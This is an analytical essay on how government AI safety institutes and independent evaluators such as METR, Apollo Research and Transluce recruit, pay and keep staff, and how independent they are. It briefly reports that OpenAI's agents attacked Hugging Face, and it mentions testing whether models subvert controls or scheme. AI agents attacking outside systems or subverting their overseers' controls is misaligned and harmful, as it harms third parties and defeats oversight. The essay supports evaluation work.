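The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard.

These choices are good evidence that some capable people will accept much less money for this work. But a newspaper's account of AISI's staff leaves out the people who turned the institute down, so it can't show how many strong candidates the pay puts off. Some of the sacrifice may be temporary, because a tester sees unreleased models from several companies, publishes research and meets senior officials, which could raise her salary in a later job.

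An engineer who has to sell her shares in her old employer before testing its models could lose more from the sale than from a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and a possible $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth £10,000 at the earlier value would be worth £2.25 million at the later one, before allowing for dilution from new shares.

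AISI's advertisement sets no minimum term, so a tour lasts as long as the person chooses. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, put AISI's technical staff at about 90 of roughly 250 employees that August. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute gave the technical figure as more than 100. (The New York Times' "roughly 100 employees" probably refers to technical staff alone.)

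Headcounts don't show turnover, because an institute that hires 60 people and loses 50 grows by as much as one that hires 10 and loses nobody. If technical staff serve two-year terms, an institute with 100 of them must hire 50 people a year to stay the same size, and its average tester has been there for only a year. With four-year terms, it would hire 25 a year, and its average tester would have been there for two years. But short terms bring in people with recent knowledge of how companies build models, which matters because the field changes fast.

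The few moves on record show no usual destination for people who leave. According to Transformer, Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office, while at least two people moved the other way in 2025. Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI, stepped back from her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason. AISI kept some of her expertise because she remains vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

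### Stress and sick leave

Salary comparisons leave out the strain of the work. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had taken sick leave for stress. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary, adds that they were receiving counselling and that four other sources attributed the stress to tight deadlines for testing models. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same report, also describes low morale and burnout.

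"Several" people out of about 250 is too vague to compare with rates at other workplaces, and the sources were anonymous. Still, the reported cause is plausible. AISI tests models before release, but developers decide when to launch them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI published its findings six days later. Higher salaries don't give testers more time, but hiring more testers or getting earlier access to models would help.

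The mission itself may add to the stress. A former AISI employee told the Financial Times that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. According to Babel, the former employee also said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in what models can do. The first section's worked example valued the mission at a fixed £60,000 for every candidate, but for these testers it may be worth more than that at first and much less after a year of alarming results.

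AISI's workload is also growing. At the end of November 2026, 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. The institute also had new leaders by then. Adam Beaumont had been interim director in the spring, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors.

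### The EU AI Office: lower pay, lower tax and a long wait

The European Commission opened the AI Office in 2024 and recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds that March and July. Transformer reported that later advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these salaries were good for almost any other sector but that for AI experts "they don't compete".

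The pay gap between EU staff and AISI is smaller than it looks, because EU staff pay a fairly light EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. The top EU salary of $120,000 is about £89,000 before that tax, at Transformer's exchange rate. AISI's top salary of £145,000 is also about £89,000 after English income tax and national insurance. The British job therefore pays more after tax by roughly the amount of the EU tax, not by the £56,000 difference in advertised salaries. This comparison leaves out pensions and relocation allowances and covers only the top of each range.

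Some strong candidates have accepted the terms. The first member of the AI Office's safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller joined from Google. But the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, filled in.

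In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming prices and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Such experience may matter less for the head of an enforcement unit, who has to know how to use the Commission's powers, than for someone who designs tests. The lead scientific adviser is supposed to supply the technical judgement, but in autumn 2025 the AI Office still hadn't filled that post, for which applications had closed the previous December.

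The European Commission's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and meant to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. By June 2026 it had "more than 140", including over 40 in the safety unit, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Between a quarter and a third of the staff therefore work on AI safety, and most of them have technical backgrounds.

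Counts from late July are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, and tportal reported 37 officials. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 additional people who would start monitoring companies. That figure is so close to the other two that AP may have been describing the existing unit rather than new recruits.

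The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call, should bring in about 40 more people during 2027 if the budget allows. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join in function group IV, the highest grade for contract staff, and paralegals in group III. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Even staff who like the job and do it well must therefore plan from the start for their next employer, which may be a company they have supervised.

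Candidates need EU citizenship and a working knowledge of two EU languages. They had to apply by 8 September 2026 and register in a separate database. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission looks for the best matches and may invite them to sit multiple-choice tests, attend an interview or both, though passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Slow hiring causes adverse selection even if the pay is competitive. Suppose a strong candidate has a 30 per cent chance each month of accepting another offer, and a weaker one has a 10 per cent chance. After six months, 12 per cent of the strong candidates and 53 per cent of the weaker ones are still available, so a pool that began with equal numbers has more than four weaker candidates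 for every strong one.

### The American centre: a quick route into an unstable job

CAISI can avoid some of this delay. It advertises for technical staff under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency facing a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants. The hiring official receives the applications of everyone who meets the minimum requirements. Those requirements suit ordinary computing jobs better than AI research. Applicants must show attention to detail and customer service on a résumé of no more than two pages, and they can't use education to qualify. A new doctorate in machine learning therefore counts only if the candidate can present the work behind it as experience.

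The jobs are in bands ZP-IV and ZP-V of NIST's own pay system, which require experience equivalent to grades GS-12 and GS-14 on the main federal scale. Most federal salaries, including the supplement for expensive cities, couldn't exceed $195,200 in 2025. The New York Times converted AISI's £145,000 into about $195,000. If NIST pays its top band up to the $195,200 limit, the British and American maximums are almost the same.

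CAISI is the only one of the three to advertise accountability-linked pay, through what NIST describes as a pay-for-performance system. A recruit may also have to complete a one-year trial, after which her employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs and the efficiency of the federal service as well as her performance and conduct. She can't control the first two, so they have the same effect as the noise in the first section's contract and deter strong candidates most.

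Recent events give candidates reason to worry about this. In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

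CAISI's reporting line has also shifted. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

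CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. This makes its jobs less valuable to specialists, who can use published work to show future employers their skills. AISI advertises opportunities to publish, although it also keeps some findings private.

The figure of about $10 million a year for CAISI's budget has much better support than the $55 million given in some accounts. The New York Times used the lower figure in May, the Associated Press used it in November, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* repeated it at the end of November. Transformer gives $55 million as the dollar value of the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, not as CAISI's budget. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

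Congress could make the centre more secure. In June a House committee approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### How much of the difference is pay?

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit. Pay, including the British allowance, probably explains only part of this gap, because the two bodies' top salaries are fairly close after tax. Still, Transformer's sources think that rigid pay scales have hurt the AI Office.

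Comparison with the United States makes pay look even less important. AISI's maximum salary is 58 per cent of the lowest salary in Anthropic's British advertisement. The American ceiling is 56 per cent of $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's US salary range for alignment work. The two governments therefore offer nearly the same pay relative to Anthropic, yet Britain has a large, growing institute and the United States has a small centre without a permanent director. The obvious differences between the two are total budget and stability.

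AISI began in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's reported funding, and can hire from almost any country. Hogarth told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It is in London, where many European specialists already live. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, told Transformer that these specialists tend to choose the United States or European centres such as London and Paris over Brussels.

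Access to models may matter as much as any of these. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. AISI says on its website that it has privileged access to companies' development methods, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't learn how companies train the leading models. The AI Office relied on informal cooperation until August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access and documents (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

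The two bodies also want somewhat different people. Someone who enjoys breaking safeguards may dislike preparing a legal case against a company, whatever the salary. The AI Office needs staff who can do both or work closely with those who do.

The AI Office's next hiring round, in 2027, will partly test whether access to models attracts stronger specialists. The office will recruit on standard contract grades, but recruits will now be able to examine models that companies must hand over. If it attracts much stronger specialists than in 2024, access is a more likely explanation than pay. Rising public alarm about AI could produce the same improvement, so the office would also need to ask candidates why they accepted or refused job offers.

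### Special pay scales, secondments and surge hiring

A special pay scale is the most direct remedy, and AISI's allowance shows that a government can create one without rewriting its whole civil service scale. For a well-funded testing body, the cost can be a small share of the budget. Paying each of 100 technical staff an extra £50,000 would cost £5 million a year before employer's costs, less than 8 per cent of AISI's annual funding. But for an American centre with 40 specialists, an extra $50,000 each would take up a fifth of the $10 million budget.

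One objection is fairness. A civil servant who earns AISI's top base salary but doesn't get the allowance makes about half as much as a colleague who does, and AISI also depends on its policy and operations staff. Another objection is that no plausible public salary will match a multimillion-dollar package, so the money may go mostly to people who would have come anyway. Higher pay might even attract people who care less about the mission, which researchers have tested with other public jobs.

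A special pay scale also requires a way to identify the people who deserve its upper levels. AISI sets pay by the scope of the role and relevant experience, after a selection process that can include a research interview and a technical assessment. If those methods can't distinguish a gifted tester from a merely experienced one, the scale will reward years of experience, and gifted junior candidates will have less reason to join.

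Government offices can avoid the limits of their pay scales by borrowing people from other employers. AISI advertises secondments as another way to join. NIST takes guest researchers, who work there without becoming federal employees, and American agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for two years, renewable for two more. The AI Office can appoint members of its scientific panel to carry out evaluations. Borrowed specialists can provide skills that a small office needs only occasionally, without giving up their careers.

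However, the people with the most recent knowledge work at AI companies, and borrowing them creates a conflict of interest. A secondee who expects to return to a company, and may still own its shares, has reason to go easy on its models and be hard on its competitors'. Competitors would also hesitate to show her an unreleased system. CAISI requires annual financial disclosure from its own staff, and the AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules, but disclosing an interest doesn't remove it. Governments could borrow staff only from universities and non-profits, though Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the leading models is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

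Surge hiring means recruiting many people quickly, usually with new money and fewer rules. Demand for it is strong in Brussels. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units together needed at least 200 staff. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Britain has the money for a surge. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest another £120 million in AISI. The number of testers this adds depends on how many years the money has to last and how much of it goes on computing.

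A hiring surge risks lowering standards. Suppose 400 people apply, their ability follows a bell curve, and the employer can rank them perfectly. The best 40 would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the typical applicant and the next 40 about 1.05, so doubling the intake from 40 to 80 would add a much weaker group. The employer can avoid this only by attracting more good applicants, through better terms or a wider search. New recruits also need training from experienced testers, who at AISI are already short of time.

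The United States is running a surge of this kind in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity agency lost more than a third of its workforce to layoffs, buyouts and early retirements in 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, the agency then waived limits on its own hiring, added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected over 400 more within months. A separate programme, the US Tech Force, hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies to secure government systems.

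So a government can recruit technical staff in large numbers when it decides to. But in September about 250 of the cybersecurity agency's prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance, and the candidates with the best alternatives are the most likely to drop out during the wait. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, warned that former staff would be hard to win back after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

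## Independent evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the embedded teams

In the summer of 2026, independent evaluation was still a small field of mostly non-profit organisations. By the autumn, AI companies had promised to let evaluators work on their premises, the White House had endorsed outside auditing, and California had passed two laws on it. The evaluators then had to compete for staff with employers who can offer shares.

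### A small field with new money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reported. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

With the new funding commitments, METR could now match an AI company's base pay for a while if it chose to. Paying 50 people $500,000 a year each, the top of Anthropic's advertised range for alignment researchers, would cost $25 million a year. The commitments would cover nearly three years of those salaries, with nothing left for other costs. METR can't match the equity, because a non-profit has no shares to give.

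For-profit evaluators can offer their staff shares. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how well models handle the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, could make its staff much richer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Shares in such a firm may attract people whom a non-profit's salary wouldn't, but the value of those shares can depend on the AI developers that the firm evaluates.

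Faculty also benefits from being the specialist AI business of Accenture, because a large consultancy can move people it already employs onto a new contract, while a small non-profit usually has to recruit them. Apollo Research has been recruiting, and in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) it announced a Washington office and plans to hire more researchers, policy staff and national security specialists in the second half of the year.

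An investigation in the summer suggests how few people do this work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. More investigators or more days would have helped, because they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

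### The embedded evaluator's job

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees were working inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce. The table compares three of these arrangements. Reuters reported most of the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the teams at OpenAI.

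| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
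| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI joins the loop for others | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, on released models only, with redactions |

The six METR researchers at Anthropic remain METR employees. They have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to treat them much like colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026). They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

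Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting at the lowest level with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A biologist who wants to make her findings public would have reason to prefer METR's terms if the salary were the same.

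Most of these evaluators don't take the companies' money. According to CNBC, Anthropic has said that METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funding to pilot parts of embedded evaluation. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers their computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models.

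OpenAI has given assessors narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved (both reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

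Apollo's terms also limit how its evaluators can use what people tell them. If an OpenAI engineer says that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can't publish the claim unless it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Because Apollo can't publish a claim just because an employee said it, the job suits people who can find evidence in data and code better than people whose main skill is interviewing.

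Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but someone who wants to hold a developer to account would probably choose another of the four.

Embedded roles attract strong candidates partly by letting them see unreleased models and internal records that they could otherwise see only by joining the company. Restrictions on publishing make this access less attractive. Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, so their peers won't see what may be their most original work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the full version of their findings.

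OpenAI must also review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but they give the company a say in who checks it. OpenAI could presumably cite confidentiality to refuse a researcher it had dismissed, such as one of the three it fired in October, however well qualified.

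Learning a company's systems takes up more of a short project. An evaluator who needs two weeks to do so loses a third of a six-week pilot, but only an eighth of a four-month one. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Even the larger teams may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what an employee is given to read.

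### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR had already finished a different assessment of Anthropic with unusually deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for 11 weeks between August and October and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

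METR took no payment and was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted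 that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish's reason is serious, because evidence about what speeds up AI research can also be used to speed it up. But keeping the best evidence inside the company makes recruitment harder, because the company's own managers may then be the only people who can tell an excellent evaluator from an adequate one, and they may want to hire the excellent one themselves.

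### Independence rules and the people they exclude

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which its members work. It bars the company under evaluation from having financial or organisational control over the evaluator, and requires disclosure of most other conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the OpenAI pilot.

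*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in what evaluators must disclose. An evaluator must state whether any of its staff on a project also work for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't have to mention that one of them left the developer last month or has an offer to start there next month. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

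Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among other companies. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman learned of those talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was apparently more open than the standard required. A reader would want to know about both cases, though neither shows that the findings were biased.

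Evaluators would lose few recruits by requiring disclosure on PNAS's terms, but many by banning anyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for six posts, their ability follows a bell curve, and the ban would exclude 60 of them. If the evaluator can rank applicants perfectly, its six hires would average about 1.95 standard deviations above the typical applicant without the ban and about 1.5 with it. The real loss would probably be greater, because recent experience of building models helps people to examine them, and someone who completed a four-year wait in December 2026 would have left the industry within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

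Rules against holding equity exclude many of the same people. A former Anthropic researcher who had to sell her shares before joining an evaluator could lose more from the sale than from the lower salary, as could a recruit to a government institute. She may not be able to sell at all, since shares in a private company can usually be sold only with the company's permission. Letting her keep them would give her a financial stake in the evaluation's result, and one bad report could matter a great deal to a company approaching a stock market listing, as Anthropic is.

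An evaluator could employ her but keep her off Anthropic work. That would only partly help, because she would then be judging Anthropic's competitors. The same problem can affect a whole firm. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work for that reason alone.

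For conflicts of this sort, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing company join a panel's discussion, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent employee of a developer explain how the developer's systems work and suggest where to look, while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions. The evaluator would still benefit from most of her knowledge, although she could steer her colleagues away from a problem.

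Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they come from an evaluator's possible future job than from a past one. An embedded evaluator spends months showing her skill to a company that can pay her more than her employer does. The chance of an offer may attract ambitious candidates to evaluation, but it also gives them a reason to please the company. A cool-off period reduces this incentive by making people wait before moving to a company they have evaluated. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such a rule costs the best candidates the most, because they can expect the best offers. If OpenAI would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than she earns now, a one-year wait costs her $200,000.

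### Who should pay the evaluators?

Evaluators could afford more staff if they charged the companies they evaluate. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work. This arrangement lets people with the right skills do the job for a commercial salary without depending on a donor. But the client can take its business elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder whether work will stop after an unfavourable report.

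Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the danger to that posed by credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once.

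Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure, because an evaluator also needs the company's permission to return. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

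Pooled funding is the main proposal for ending evaluators' financial dependence on the developers they assess. Companies, governments or both would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no developer could reward a lenient report with another contract. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports the idea. Anthropic also thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Researchers tested central payment, along with other changes, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

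The sums needn't be large by the industry's standards. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which encourages each to use an outside auditor or evaluator. If each paid $10 million a year into a fund and an evaluator cost $500,000 a year including overheads, the fund would support 120 evaluators, more than twice METR's staff.

A fund of this kind would leave several problems unsolved. If companies still chose which evaluators to admit and what to show them, evaluators would still depend on the companies' goodwill. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the results could stop paying. Government money has its own risks, as the instability at CAISI shows. Someone would also have to assign evaluators to companies. Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but Scholl argues that it would also eliminate the competition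 that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods.

His last objection seems weaker than the others. Evaluators could still compete for a place on the list the fund chose from, if the fund could recognise good work and drop evaluators who did poor work. The value of pooled funding therefore depends on whether anyone can measure an evaluator's competence.

### Laws that create demand, and whether they select for skill

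In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful systems and what should count as an adequate audit. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

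Demand for independent evaluators is growing elsewhere too. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards verification organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would bring them into federal law. Nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. Placing six evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would alone require 36 people, most of METR's staff.

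The policy non-profit Fathom designed the best-known version of the verification scheme. Under this scheme, a government sets safety standards and licenses organisations to test whether developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part get some protection from legal liability. An organisation that fails to ensure that developers meet the standards can lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that evaluators would otherwise come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work.

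A steady legal requirement would make evaluation a safer career, so more people might train for it, though it wouldn't necessarily attract the best of them. Scholl expects licensed organisations to do the minimum that the rules demand and to compete on speed and cost. Organisations that compete on cost will hire cheaper staff, and one that pays for exceptional people will find it hard to recover the expense from a client who only wants a certificate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly argues that companies that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do as little as they can.

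Clients can learn little about an auditor's skill from registration alone. A registry can establish who an auditor is and what conflicts it has declared, which helps keep out the plainly unsuitable. AEF-1 covers access and independence, so an incompetent evaluator could satisfy it in full. Licensing bodies could require qualifications, but O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list skills ranging from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health and physical safety. No single degree covers all of these, and a strict entry requirement might exclude self-taught people who are very good at breaking models.

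A licensing body could measure competence more directly by planting flaws in a model and counting how many each applicant finds. The first section's two reviewers, who catch 90 and 50 per cent of serious flaws, would usually both have clean records after 20 ordinary reviews. In a model with 20 planted flaws, the careful one would find about 18 and the careless one about 10. The body would have to keep inventing new flaws, since evaluators would soon learn to look for the old ones. The test also wouldn't measure whether someone will report bad news to a client.

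Publishing evaluations could supply some of the missing information. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking AI companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as the company's own safety employees. If two groups examined the same model separately and one found a serious flaw that the other missed, a client would learn something about the quality of both groups' work.

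### Paying for each flaw

Rewards for reported flaws are an existing form of pay by results. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* announced a $500,000 red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The organisers of such a contest don't need to judge an entrant's background, because they can check the flaw itself.

In the Roy model's terms, such a contest rewards skill steeply, but the expected pay is low. If 500 teams entered, the average team would win $1,000, and a team with ten times the average chance could expect about $10,000. That won't persuade anyone to leave a job that pays $350,000 a year, so the contest will mostly attract people who enter in their spare time or don't have such a job.

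Contests and bounties also leave much of an evaluator's work unpaid. Someone who searches carefully for a month and finds no flaws earns nothing, even though a regulator may need to know that result before a launch. A bounty hunter outside the company can't see whether managers ignored a warning or someone switched off a monitoring system during training. And if obscure, dangerous flaws pay no more than obvious ones, she has an incentive to look for the obvious ones.

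An evaluator that paid its staff mainly by the number of flaws they found would therefore attract people who find flaws quickly and confidently, and lose those who are good at deciding whether a system is safe enough. A contest may be more useful for recruitment, because a winner without a doctorate or industry contacts has shown a skill that would not have been apparent from her CV. An organisation like METR could then offer her a salary.

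## American teachers since the 1960s: what flat pay did to who teaches

Nobody has tested enough AI evaluators, over enough years, to show whether pay changes who becomes one. Researchers can study this question for American schoolteachers, because national surveys tested several generations of high school students and asked them years later what job they did. Over the same decades, teachers' pay became much flatter and women gained access to better-paid professions. According to the Roy model, either change should draw the ablest people out of teaching.

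### A small fall in the average, a large one at the top

Corcoran, Evans and Schwab (2004), in *Women, the Labor Market, and the Declining Relative Quality of Teachers*, combined five surveys of people who left high school between 1957 and 1992. They looked at each group at about age 26 and ranked the women by their scores on a high-school test of verbal and mathematical skills. A woman at the 67th percentile outscored about 67 per cent of the women who finished high school when she did.

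| New female teachers | 1964 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile rank | 67 | 64 |
| Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Share who came from the top tenth | Over 20% | 11% |
| Share who came from the lowest six-tenths | 32–35% | Nearly 42% |
| Estimated chance that a woman in the top tenth became a teacher | 17% | 8% |

The average teacher ranked only about three points lower in 2000 than in 1964. But teaching attracted more than twice its proportionate share of the top tenth in 1964, and hardly more than its share by 2000. A school district that tracked only the average score of its recruits would have noticed little change. An AI testing institute could make the same mistake, which would be serious if a few exceptional people find most of the dangerous flaws.

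The chance that a top-scoring woman would teach was lowest in the 1992 survey, at about 6 per cent on the same estimates, and then recovered slightly. In an earlier version whose data ended in 1992, Corcoran and colleagues reported a fall from almost 20 per cent to under 4 per cent. This fall overstates the change up to 2000.

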